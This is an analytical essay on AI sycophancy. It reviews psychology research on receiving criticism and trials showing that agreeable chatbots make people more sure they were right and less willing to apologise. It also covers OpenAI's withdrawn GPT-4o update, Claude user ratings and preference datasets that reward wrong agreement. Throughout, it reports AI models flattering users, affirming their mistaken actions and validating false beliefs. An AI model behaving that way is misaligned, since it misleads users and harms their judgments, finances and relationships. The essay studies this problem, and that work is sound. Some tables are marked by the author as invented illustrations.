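Some of these reactions depend on how the critic presents the criticism. The best-known experiments studied school and university students who had reason to suspect that a critic was prejudiced.

Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave Black and White university students critical comments on their writing. When the comments came alone, Black students rated the reviewer as more biased than White students did, and were less motivated to revise. The gap closed when the reviewer also said that the comments reflected high standards and that the student could meet them. Adding only general praise, or only the statement about high standards, worked less well.

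Yeager and colleagues (2014) tested two ways of presenting criticism to 13-year-olds. Teachers wrote critical comments on essays as usual, and the researchers randomly attached one of two notes. One said the teacher was giving the comments because they had high expectations and believed the pupil could meet them. The other said only that the comments were there to provide feedback. Among Black pupils, the share who revised their essay rose from 17% with the plain note to just over 70% with the high-expectations note. Among White pupils, it rose from 62% to 87%.

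Both notes gave a reason for the comments, so the experiment shows that the choice of reason can matter, not that any reason will do. It had only 44 pupils, about 11 for each combination of race and note, so the percentages could easily have been quite different in another school. In a second study of similar size, the note led to better final drafts, again mostly among Black pupils. The effect was strongest for those who distrusted their school, which suggests that the note works by easing suspicion of the critic's motives. Users who don't suspect an assistant of prejudice may gain little from such a note.

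An assistant would also need grounds for the assurance. The teachers knew their pupils, but an assistant that tells every user "I know you can reach this standard" would often be making it up. For the business plan, the assistant could truthfully say that the founder has already run one careful pilot and could answer the open question with a longer pilot.

Self-affirmation prepares the recipient instead of changing the message. Before people read something threatening, they write for a few minutes about a value that matters to them, such as family or religion. The theory is that a person who feels secure in general can more easily admit a particular fault. Epton and colleagues (2015) combined experiments in which people then read unwelcome health information, and found that self-affirmation increased acceptance of the message by 0.17 standard deviations and later healthy behaviour by 0.32.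 Both effects are small, and the plausible range for acceptance extended almost to zero.

Early studies in schools found that such exercises raised the grades of pupils from minority groups. When Hanselman and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise with a second large group of pupils in the same American school district, the earlier benefit did not reappear. Grades are a different outcome from accepting criticism, but the result is a reason to be cautious about early findings from small samples.

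Fishbach's other suggestions for helping people learn from failure include describing it as slow progress instead of a lack of commitment, asking what could have gone differently, and asking the person to advise someone else in the same position. In one study, students who learned to work through their errors did better on a state algebra exam than a comparison group. Some of these methods have more evidence behind them than others, and several were tested only on students.

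Keeping attention on the task has the broadest support because it draws on Kluger and DeNisi's large collection of studies, though even that evidence comes mostly from comparing different experiments. It is also the easiest for an assistant to adopt, because it requires no claim about the user. For example, an assistant could tell a founder "the forecast assumes customers stay 24 months, and the pilot average was four" instead of "you overlooked your own pilot data". Both convey the same fact, but the first directs the founder to the spreadsheet and makes it obvious that the next step is to work out why the two numbers differ.

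### What a low rating records

Suppose a founder gives the reply about the $30 loss two stars out of five. They may think the content is wrong, perhaps because the pilot ran during a delivery strike that the assistant didn't know about. They may accept the content but dislike the lecturing tone. Or they may object to neither but feel hurt. The rating used in preference-based training is the same in all three cases, but a developer would want to correct the reply in the first, change its tone in the second, and leave it alone in the third.

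Researchers can't separate these causes with a single score, but they can separate the first two by varying content and delivery independently. They would write four replies to the same plan, two that report the loss and two that leave it out. In each pair, one reply would be blunt and the other would use task-focused wording and a truthful assurance. The two replies that report the loss must give the same facts with the same confidence, and readers should be able to state the loss after reading either one.

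Here are some invented average ratings out of ten:

| | Blunt delivery | Considerate delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the loss | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Reports the loss | 4.4 | 6.6 |

In the full table, reporting the loss lowers the score by 2.0 points when the assistant is blunt but only 0.4 when it is considerate. Considerate delivery would therefore recover 2.2 of the 2.6 points between blunt criticism (4.4) and friendly praise (7.0) without leaving anything out. A developer who compared only those two conditions might conclude that users don't want to hear about losses.

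To measure the sting, researchers could have each participant write a short business plan and then rate a reply either to their own plan or to a stranger's. If reporting a loss lowers ratings by 2.0 points for people's own plans and by 0.8 for strangers' plans, the 1.2-point difference is an estimate of the sting. People also know things about their own plans that strangers don't, so participants should separately say whether they think the criticism is accurate. Coutts's results with dice are a reason to include some plans where the flaw has no bearing on anyone's ability, such as a supplier going bankrupt, in case people react the same way to any bad news.

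The experiment would need to be fairly large, because the sting is a difference between two differences. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and each person rates one reply, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point sting requires about 125 people in each of four groups, or 500 people for a single style of delivery. The experiment should also include some sound plans, paired with replies that invent a flaw. Without them, an assistant could score well by criticising everything politely.

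Developers could use the same separation when they collect training data. Raters would choose between two replies that both report the loss, so the assistant could learn only how to report it from their choices. A separate check of the plan's figures would determine whether the reply has to report the loss, regardless of how anyone felt about reading them.

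## Trials of people taking advice from AI

In most of the experiments so far, the advice came from another person or appeared as a number on a screen. Since 2025, researchers have also run large trials in which people discuss their own problems with a chatbot. In some trials researchers controlled how agreeable the chatbot was, and in one they asked people weeks later what they had done. Most of the conversations were about quarrels, habits and relationships, so they only partly resemble a founder's conversation about a business plan.

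### How often models side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used three collections of text, including one from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault.

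| What the models responded to | Human replies endorsing the action | Model replies endorsing the action |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 48 points higher on average |
| 2,000 Reddit conflicts in which voters blamed the poster | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts | no comparison | 47% |

In the headline result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it is a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, and the models' rate on the general requests would be about 87%, more than twice the human rate.

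Only the general requests allow a fair comparison with people. The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers the voters had blamed. Models still sided with the writers of those posts about half the time.

The rates also leave out every reply that took no clear side. On the general requests, the median model gave only 885 replies that clearly endorsed the action or clearly did not. In the preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) excluded implicit endorsements, such as answering a question without commenting on the action behind it, because graders could not reliably tell these from neutral replies. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern. But a reply that suggests a stronger opening paragraph for the business plan and omits the $30 loss would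 probably be excluded.

### Being told you were right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit conflicts in which voters had blamed the poster but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had not. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat each participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

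The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable reply compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
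| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the real conflicts, agreement from the chatbot made people about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more, rating its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with.

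Changing how the advice was presented did little to protect people. A warm, informal tone did not alter its effect on their judgments. Participants rated a reply more highly when told that a person had written it, but they were swayed just as much when they believed it came from an AI. Those who saw the advisor as more objective were swayed more.

The comparison is seriously limited because it tests an agreeing chatbot against a critical one, with no neutral version. If a neutral chatbot would have left people halfway between the two groups, half of each effect would come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as implied approval.

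Also, no independent party judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. The chatbot was instructed to be agreeable or critical before it received the story, so some people in the agreeable group were presumably right, and some in the critical group may have decided to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm from sycophancy because voters had already judged the behaviour wrong.

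The ratings suggest that people tolerated criticism fairly well. Cheng and colleagues' preprint reports the 0.46-point quality gap in the real conflicts as 9%, which implies that even the critical chatbot averaged about five out of seven. The effect on people's belief that they were right was more than twice as large as the effect on their ratings, so a developer who tracked only the ratings would see a modest preference for agreement and miss the larger change in belief.

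### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. Their five studies included 3,075 people in the United States. The sycophantic chatbot actively affirmed users' views and reasoning. The neutral one gave several perspectives without taking a side, and a second step removed any validating language left in its replies. Two studies also included a challenging chatbot that pointed out flaws and contradictions.

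The first three studies examined what people want from different advisors. In one, 228 people described a personal problem. Those who imagined discussing it with someone close placed more importance on emotional support (by 0.77 standard deviations) and validation (0.64) than those who imagined discussing it with an AI, but the two groups wanted practical information about equally. Another 391 people then talked to a chatbot. They rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for emotional support (0.54) and validation (0.73), with no reliable difference in information. The sycophantic chatbot therefore provided more of what people usually look for from people close to them.

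Talking to the sycophantic chatbot also changed what people expected from their friends. Among 592 participants, those who had talked to it expected to need slightly more effort to make a chosen confidant understand the same problem (0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

For the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations in which their plans or behaviour might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical agreement had a good chance of doing harm in these situations.

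People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew even though neither had any memory of earlier conversations. They also found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful, felt better after talking to it and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. The final surveys showed no gain in how well they felt understood by other people or in their willingness to admit they might be wrong.

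People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, so people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70. That difference of 0.20 standard deviations would put the average person in the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The two groups spent the same amount of time with other people.

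Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people find human company less satisfying when a chatbot comes close to matching it. People felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group. A statistical analysis linked the smaller gap to lower satisfaction, but the researchers did not vary the gap directly, so lower satisfaction might also have caused the smaller gap. The satisfaction measure was exploratory. The comparison is also with a neutral chatbot, so it does not by itself show that satisfaction fell below what it would have been without AI.

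The neutral chatbot also helps interpret Cheng and colleagues' results. Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not reliably more certain than those who used the neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as believing you are in the right, but these results suggest that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from criticism making people less sure of themselves, which may be what users need when they are in the wrong.

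### Which advisor people prefer

In Ibrahim and colleagues' last study, 500 people had short conversations about a personal problem with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, without knowing which was which. They then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

People who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that it was the most objective. Participants were asked which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to after only three exchanges with each, so a founder might pick the agreeable one for company and still want a critic to check a forecast. The other 45.4% chose a chatbot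 that did not set out to agree with them, so a company that gave everyone the agreeable chatbot would be ignoring the preference of nearly half its users.

People who are not asking for advice may judge it differently. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 people with experience in jobs such as teaching, counselling, fitness training and human resources. These raters compared replies to 50 Reddit posts from people struggling with self-discipline. For each post, they saw the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without labels.

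The raters ranked both models' replies above both Reddit comments. The models' lead grew when the raters imagined the poster following the advice for several months and ranked the replies by long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every quality, even though GPT-5 is newer and performs better on general tests. GPT-5 did seem slightly less eager to please.

Length may explain part of the models' lead. In a follow-up with 25 of the posts, the top Reddit comments averaged 113 words, while GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. When an AI improved the Reddit comments freely, they grew to 317 words on average and ranked best overall among four edited versions. When it followed the raters' suggestions and stayed close to the original length, the edited comments ranked last. The two sets of edits also differed in content, so this is only weak evidence that length mattered.

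The result is still evidence against the assumption that popular AI advice must be bad. The raters had no personal stake in hearing praise, and they preferred the models' replies even when they considered the long term. But they were predicting how the advice would benefit a stranger, and nobody checked whether the posters followed any of it.

### Following the advice

The best evidence on whether people follow AI advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its 2,302 participants were broadly representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned for a second survey two to three weeks later.

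Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The 16-point difference measures the influence of personal advice better than the 75.6% alone, because it accounts for people's tendency to say yes to such a question.

People followed advice most often for problems of intermediate severity, but 62% still followed it for problems they considered very severe. Whether they followed it did not reliably depend on how consequential, irreversible or time-consuming the recommended action was. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users do not take more care when more is at stake. Whether this is a problem depends on the quality of the advice, since following sound advice on a serious problem is sensible. An automatic filter checked each message for harmful advice before participants saw it, and the researchers later judged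 only 0.09% of messages potentially harmful.

Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model rate each conversation for sycophancy. The overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice. When the researchers later analyzed the parts of the score separately, they found that people had followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery and more attempts to win their approval. These two links are weaker evidence than the overall result because the researchers looked for them after seeing it. The researchers also had not instructed the chatbot to flatter anyone, so people inclined to follow advice may simply have drawn more flattery from it.

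People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This fits the finding from judge-advisor studies that people often ignore advice very close to their own opinion, and it gives an assistant some reason to tell users things they have not thought of.

The researchers detected no lasting effect of the advice on well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference was gone by the second survey. People who followed advice did report greater improvements in well-being, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Those who followed advice may have been more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to give answers they thought the researchers wanted. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than no conversation.

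### Why 75% is compatible with 39%

Luettgau and colleagues find it surprising that so many people followed the advice, since earlier research found that people discount advice. In the judge-advisor experiments, people moved their estimates only 39% of the way towards the advice on average. But that average can't be compared directly with the 75.6%, which is the share of people who followed the advice.

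The 100 imagined users described earlier also averaged 39%. Of these, 65 moved at least halfway towards the advice and could later say truthfully that they had followed it.

A conversation also contains more than one piece of advice. If a chatbot makes six suggestions and the user has an independent 21% chance of acting on each, the chance of acting on at least one is 1 − 0.79⁶, or about 76%. A founder who rewrote the opening paragraph as an assistant suggested but ignored its warning about the $30 loss could count as having followed its advice.

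The trial also didn't record what people would have done without the advice. Someone who already planned to exercise more, and was told to by the chatbot, could report following its advice without having changed their plans. Laboratory studies would leave this person out of the measure, because the weight of advice is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. Finally, the follow-up relied on people's own reports of what they did, while laboratory researchers can see each revised answer.

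The chatbot may still have had considerable influence, but the 75.6% can't show that people discount AI advice less than human advice. To test that, researchers would have to record people's plans before the conversation, list each recommendation and check afterwards which plans had changed.

### Advice from a chatbot that knows the user

Luettgau and colleagues gave some chatbots the user's personal details and questionnaire answers. The share of users who reported following the advice was 77.7% with this information and 73.6% without it. Users who got the personalized advice also had slightly higher well-being at the second survey than users of the other advice chatbots. Tailored advice may be easier to act on. For example, an assistant with information about a founder's savings can suggest a pilot project the founder can afford.

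Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found the opposite at first in *Tailored to you*. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version of the chatbot had the user's answers to a long survey completed beforehand, another had summaries of the user's earlier conversations, and a third had no personal information. After each conversation, participants rated how much they agreed that they would act on that day's advice.

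On the first day, agreement on a seven-point scale was 0.39 points lower with the survey-based chatbot than with the impersonal one, and 0.34 points lower with the memory-based one. Agreement rose in all three groups over the week, fastest in the survey group. That group gained 0.05 points more per session than the impersonal group, which would close about half of its initial gap over the remaining four sessions.

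Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist advice from a system that seems to know them too soon. However, the memory-based chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, and its users were almost as reluctant. Both personalised versions, unlike the impersonal one, had instructions on how to tailor their replies, and these may have made the advice worse or odder. The analysis was also exploratory. The two trials do not directly conflict, because one recorded what people said they would do that day and the other recorded what people said, weeks later, they had done.

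Personalisation did not make people more gullible in a separate test. Participants listed possible uses for a paperclip and could take suggestions from an AI, some of which were impossible. Users of the personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other users did.

### Immediate reactions and later reports

The trials differ most in when they asked people for their views, and about what.

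| Trial | Soon after the advice | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Belief in being right, willingness to repair, quality, trust, intention to return | Nothing |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | Helpfulness, feeling understood, intention to act | Satisfaction with social life, preferred source of advice |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Ratings of the advice, intention to follow, well-being | Whether they followed the advice, whether it made them feel better, well-being |
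| Akbulut and colleagues | Intention to act | Regret about sharing personal information |
| Kumar and colleagues | Outside raters' judgments and predictions | Nothing |

Cheng and colleagues measured people's immediate approval and intentions. Ibrahim and colleagues added outcomes, such as satisfaction with social life, but their main results don't include how people later judged particular advice. Akbulut and colleagues asked about regret, but only over what people had told the chatbot.

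Luettgau and colleagues came closest to measuring later endorsement. In the second survey, they asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and the average was the same for personal advice as for hobby advice. Feeling better is only part of later endorsement, however. A founder who dropped a failing plan might feel miserable but be glad of the warning, and one who borrowed the $40,000 might feel wonderful for the first three weeks and regret it later.

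Asking people right after the conversation whether they intend to follow the advice can partly substitute for a follow-up. In the UK trial, those who said they intended to were more likely to report later that they had. But an intention to follow advice is weak evidence of whether the person will later be glad they did.

None of these trials randomly varied how agreeable the chatbot was and then asked users, after they had acted, what they thought of its advice. Researchers could do this by combining Ibrahim and colleagues' three chatbots with a follow-up like the one in the UK trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between two chatbots, they would need about 390 people per chatbot to finish the trial. That means recruiting roughly 1,400 people in total if the dropout rate matched that of the three-week study. They would also need to record users'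 outcomes separately from their ratings of the advice.

The age of the models limits some findings more than others. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The 49% figure describes those models, many of which developers have since replaced. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their studies in early 2026 but used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the UK trial used a May 2024 version.

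Findings about how agreement affects people will probably stay valid longer than measurements of how often models agree, because the researchers told the chatbots how to behave. Someone who hears that they were right may react in much the same way whichever model is responding. The rate at which people follow advice is harder to generalize to newer models because it depends on how good the advice is and how much people trust the source. A model that gives better reasons or remembers months of conversation could change both.

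## What user ratings and preference datasets reward

In most of those trials, researchers told the chatbot how agreeable to be. Companies don't tell their assistants to side with users, yet the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested did so far more often than people did. The usual explanation is that people like agreement and rate it highly, and developers then train assistants on those ratings. Studies testing parts of this explanation have found that people favour agreement in some settings, but often only slightly, and that models already agree too much before developers train them on anyone's preferences.

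### The case that approval teaches flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to conclude that human preferences are probably part of the cause of sycophancy. The researchers found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing records of people choosing between answers, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Using a preference model to select answers sometimes made the answers less truthful and more sycophantic.

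These choices don't show that people reward flattery, because some of the agreement may have been warranted. To distinguish flattery from warranted agreement, researchers have to check whether the user was right.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

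OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

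A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores the criticism of the business plan 0.5 points above the praise, while a signal based on thumbs ratings scores the praise 1.5 points above the criticism. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the criticism leads by 0.30 points (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5). If the primary signal's weight drops to 70%, the praise leads by 0.10 points. With the penalty weight of 0.2 used earlier and a starting model that gives both replies equally often, the criticism's share of replies would fall from 82% to 38%, even though users' tastes stayed the same.

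OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

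This is good evidence that measures of momentary approval can miss a serious problem. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had the same weakness as the new training signal and could not check it independently. The episode is weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the cause directly.

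### What Claude's users rated highly

A much larger set of ratings comes from conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding mentioned at the start, that users approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation could put a user's beliefs at risk if Claude confirmed a false claim, their value judgments at risk if Claude decided for them what was right, and their actions if Claude made a personal decision or wrote a personal message for them.

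Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases were more common in some areas, occurring in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. When Claude put a user's beliefs at risk, it most often validated what the user already thought and rarely made something up.

The approval data came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received above-average approval. The pattern was similar across subject areas, so it does not arise simply because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding requests.

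Users who had acted on a distorted judgment or sent a drafted message gave below-average ratings, but the method can't show whether people judge advice better once they have acted on it. The researchers identified distorted actions partly by signs of regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted. Someone who sent a drafted message and was happy with it would probably not have been counted, so the low ratings mainly show that people who express regret also give low ratings.

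A similar caveat applies to the high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs. The signs of adoption included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to press thumbs up. The ratings still show a basic limit of approval as a training signal, because users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to rate the conversation poorly. Most users in this group still held the false belief when the conversation ended, even though some had already lost money or damaged relationships.

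The study's categories also differ from sycophancy. If a user asks "am I wrong?" and Claude replies that the user owes their sister an apology, the reply may count as a risk to the user's value judgments because Claude has supplied the verdict, even if it is candid and unwelcome. High ratings for such conversations might mean that people like flattery, like straight answers or, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, like to defer. Ratings of conversations that put users' beliefs at risk are more relevant to an honesty target.

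### The ratings nobody collected

Each of these users rated only the conversation they had, so we don't know how they would have rated a more candid one. Sharma and colleagues list this among the study's main limitations. Agreeable conversations could therefore get higher ratings even if every user preferred candour.

Suppose two kinds of people ask Claude about relationships. Confiding users treat it as a friend and rate it generously, while brisk users want a quick answer and are harder to please. The numbers below are invented.

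| | Thumbs up after an agreeable conversation | Thumbs up after a candid conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Confiding users | 85% | 88% |
| Brisk users | 60% | 63% |
| All ratings received | 80% | about 71% |

Both kinds of user like candour slightly better. But if confiding users account for 80% of the agreeable conversations and only 30% of the candid ones, the agreeable conversations score more than nine points higher overall. A developer who trained on these ratings would teach the model to agree, even though both groups slightly prefer candour.

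Users also choose whether to rate a conversation. If delighted users rate more often than mildly doubtful ones, the average will overstate how much people liked their conversations. The mix of raters may also change over time. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models make fewer simple errors, fewer people will leave ratings because of them, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

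Random assignment solves the first problem because it makes the people who receive each kind of reply alike on average. In Cheng and colleagues' trials, randomly assigned participants rated agreeable replies higher than critical ones. This makes it more likely that agreement explains some of the pattern in Claude's ratings, but it doesn't show how much. OpenAI's user trial also compared two versions of a model, but it measured immediate reactions, which can't show what users would think of each version later.

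### What a preference model chose

Even if users reward agreement, a developer's preference model may not. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations designed to elicit replies that would put the user's beliefs, values or actions at risk, and kept the 360 that most reliably elicited such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model labelled every reply as risky or not.

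The researchers used a method called best-of-N, in which the preference model scores N replies and the highest-scoring one is selected. A larger N gives the preference model more influence. If each reply has a 50% chance of being risky and the scores don't depend on risk, the selected reply will be risky half the time, whatever N is. With four replies, it will be risky 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴) if the model always scores risky replies higher than safe ones, and 6% of the time (0.5⁴) if it always scores them lower.

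The real preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. The share of winning replies that were risky changed little as N rose to 32. Anthropic's preference model therefore did not favor risky replies the way the thumbs ratings seem to, but it also did little to discourage Claude from giving them.

This result has limits too. A flat average could hide a preference for risky replies to some requests and against risky replies to others. The labelling was noisy, which would make any real preference look weaker. The researchers deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the sample doesn't represent ordinary use.

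### Three datasets, with the user's claim checked

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether agreement was warranted, a question the 2023 study had left open. They applied their grader to tens of thousands of recorded choices between pairs of answers in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment to see whether people had preferred the more agreeable answer. In HH-RLHF, the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer was 10.6 points higher than the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

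These gaps look small partly because the two answers were equally agreeable in 40% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 70% in Community Alignment. The next table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows which answer people chose when the two differed in agreeableness. If people did not care about the difference, each figure would be about 50%.

| When the two answers differed, how often people chose | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
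|---|---|---|---|
| the more agreeable answer | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| the answer that wrongly agreed with the user | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| the answer that wrongly challenged the user | 41% | 26% | 39% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that their results weaken the claim that human preferences teach models to flatter. In one respect they do, since more than four in ten choices went against the answer that wrongly agreed. But in HH-RLHF, people leaned towards unwarranted agreement almost as much as towards agreement in general. In Chatbot Arena, they were much better at rejecting answers that wrongly challenged the user than answers that wrongly agreed. Training a model on those votes would strongly discourage it from disputing a correct user but only weakly encourage it to correct a mistaken one.

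Training can also amplify a weak preference, as in the earlier business plan example. With the same penalty weight and no other difference between the answers, a 58% to 42% preference for the wrongly agreeing answer would lead the model to give it about five times as often as the other.

The preference for agreement also depended on the kind of claim the user had made. This table shows the gap for three kinds, in percentage points.

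| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference in the first row is mostly harmless, because people should prefer an answer that accepts a true claim. The last row, on invalid moral claims, is more worrying. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with these claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The small negative figure for Community Alignment is weak evidence, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a gap based on so few would have a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way.

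Even Community Alignment's annotators did not always reject unwarranted agreement. Those in the United States favored it for invalid factual claims (a gap of +10.1 points) but rejected it for contested claims that users made about themselves (−14.2). They may have been willing to resist users' self-flattery but less able to spot a false fact.

The gap also varied with how open users seemed to criticism, which the grader judged from their writing, for example whether they invited criticism or treated the matter as settled. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 21.8 points when users seemed closed to criticism and 13.4 when they seemed open. For invalid claims from users who seemed open, it was −3.5, so these voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This fits the experiments in which many people wanted to hear about their mistakes.

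Higher stakes did not reliably make people prefer correction. As stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. This may be because an unwelcome answer about something important hurts Chatbot Arena's voters, who asked the question themselves, more than it hurts HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. But the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and users, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a personal stake.

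All of these figures depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the main analysis with two other models as graders, the overall gap stayed positive in every dataset. But any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or whether they were equal, only 54% to 61% of the time. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and found that existing studies did not check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

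### Changing what training rewards

An audit of preferences can't show what a model would learn from them, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the choices in the three datasets. They did run a training experiment in which a language model replaced human raters. Developers often use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people, and give them a rubric, or set of grading instructions, to follow.

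The researchers picked 20 values that sound desirable, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, a model wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. No rubric mentioned sycophancy, but some came close to requiring it. For example, the rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with each rubric.

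After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise a value wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite. The rate was higher for all 20 values, with the largest difference, 6.0 percentage points, for supportiveness. After ten steps, the average difference had been only 0.3 points.

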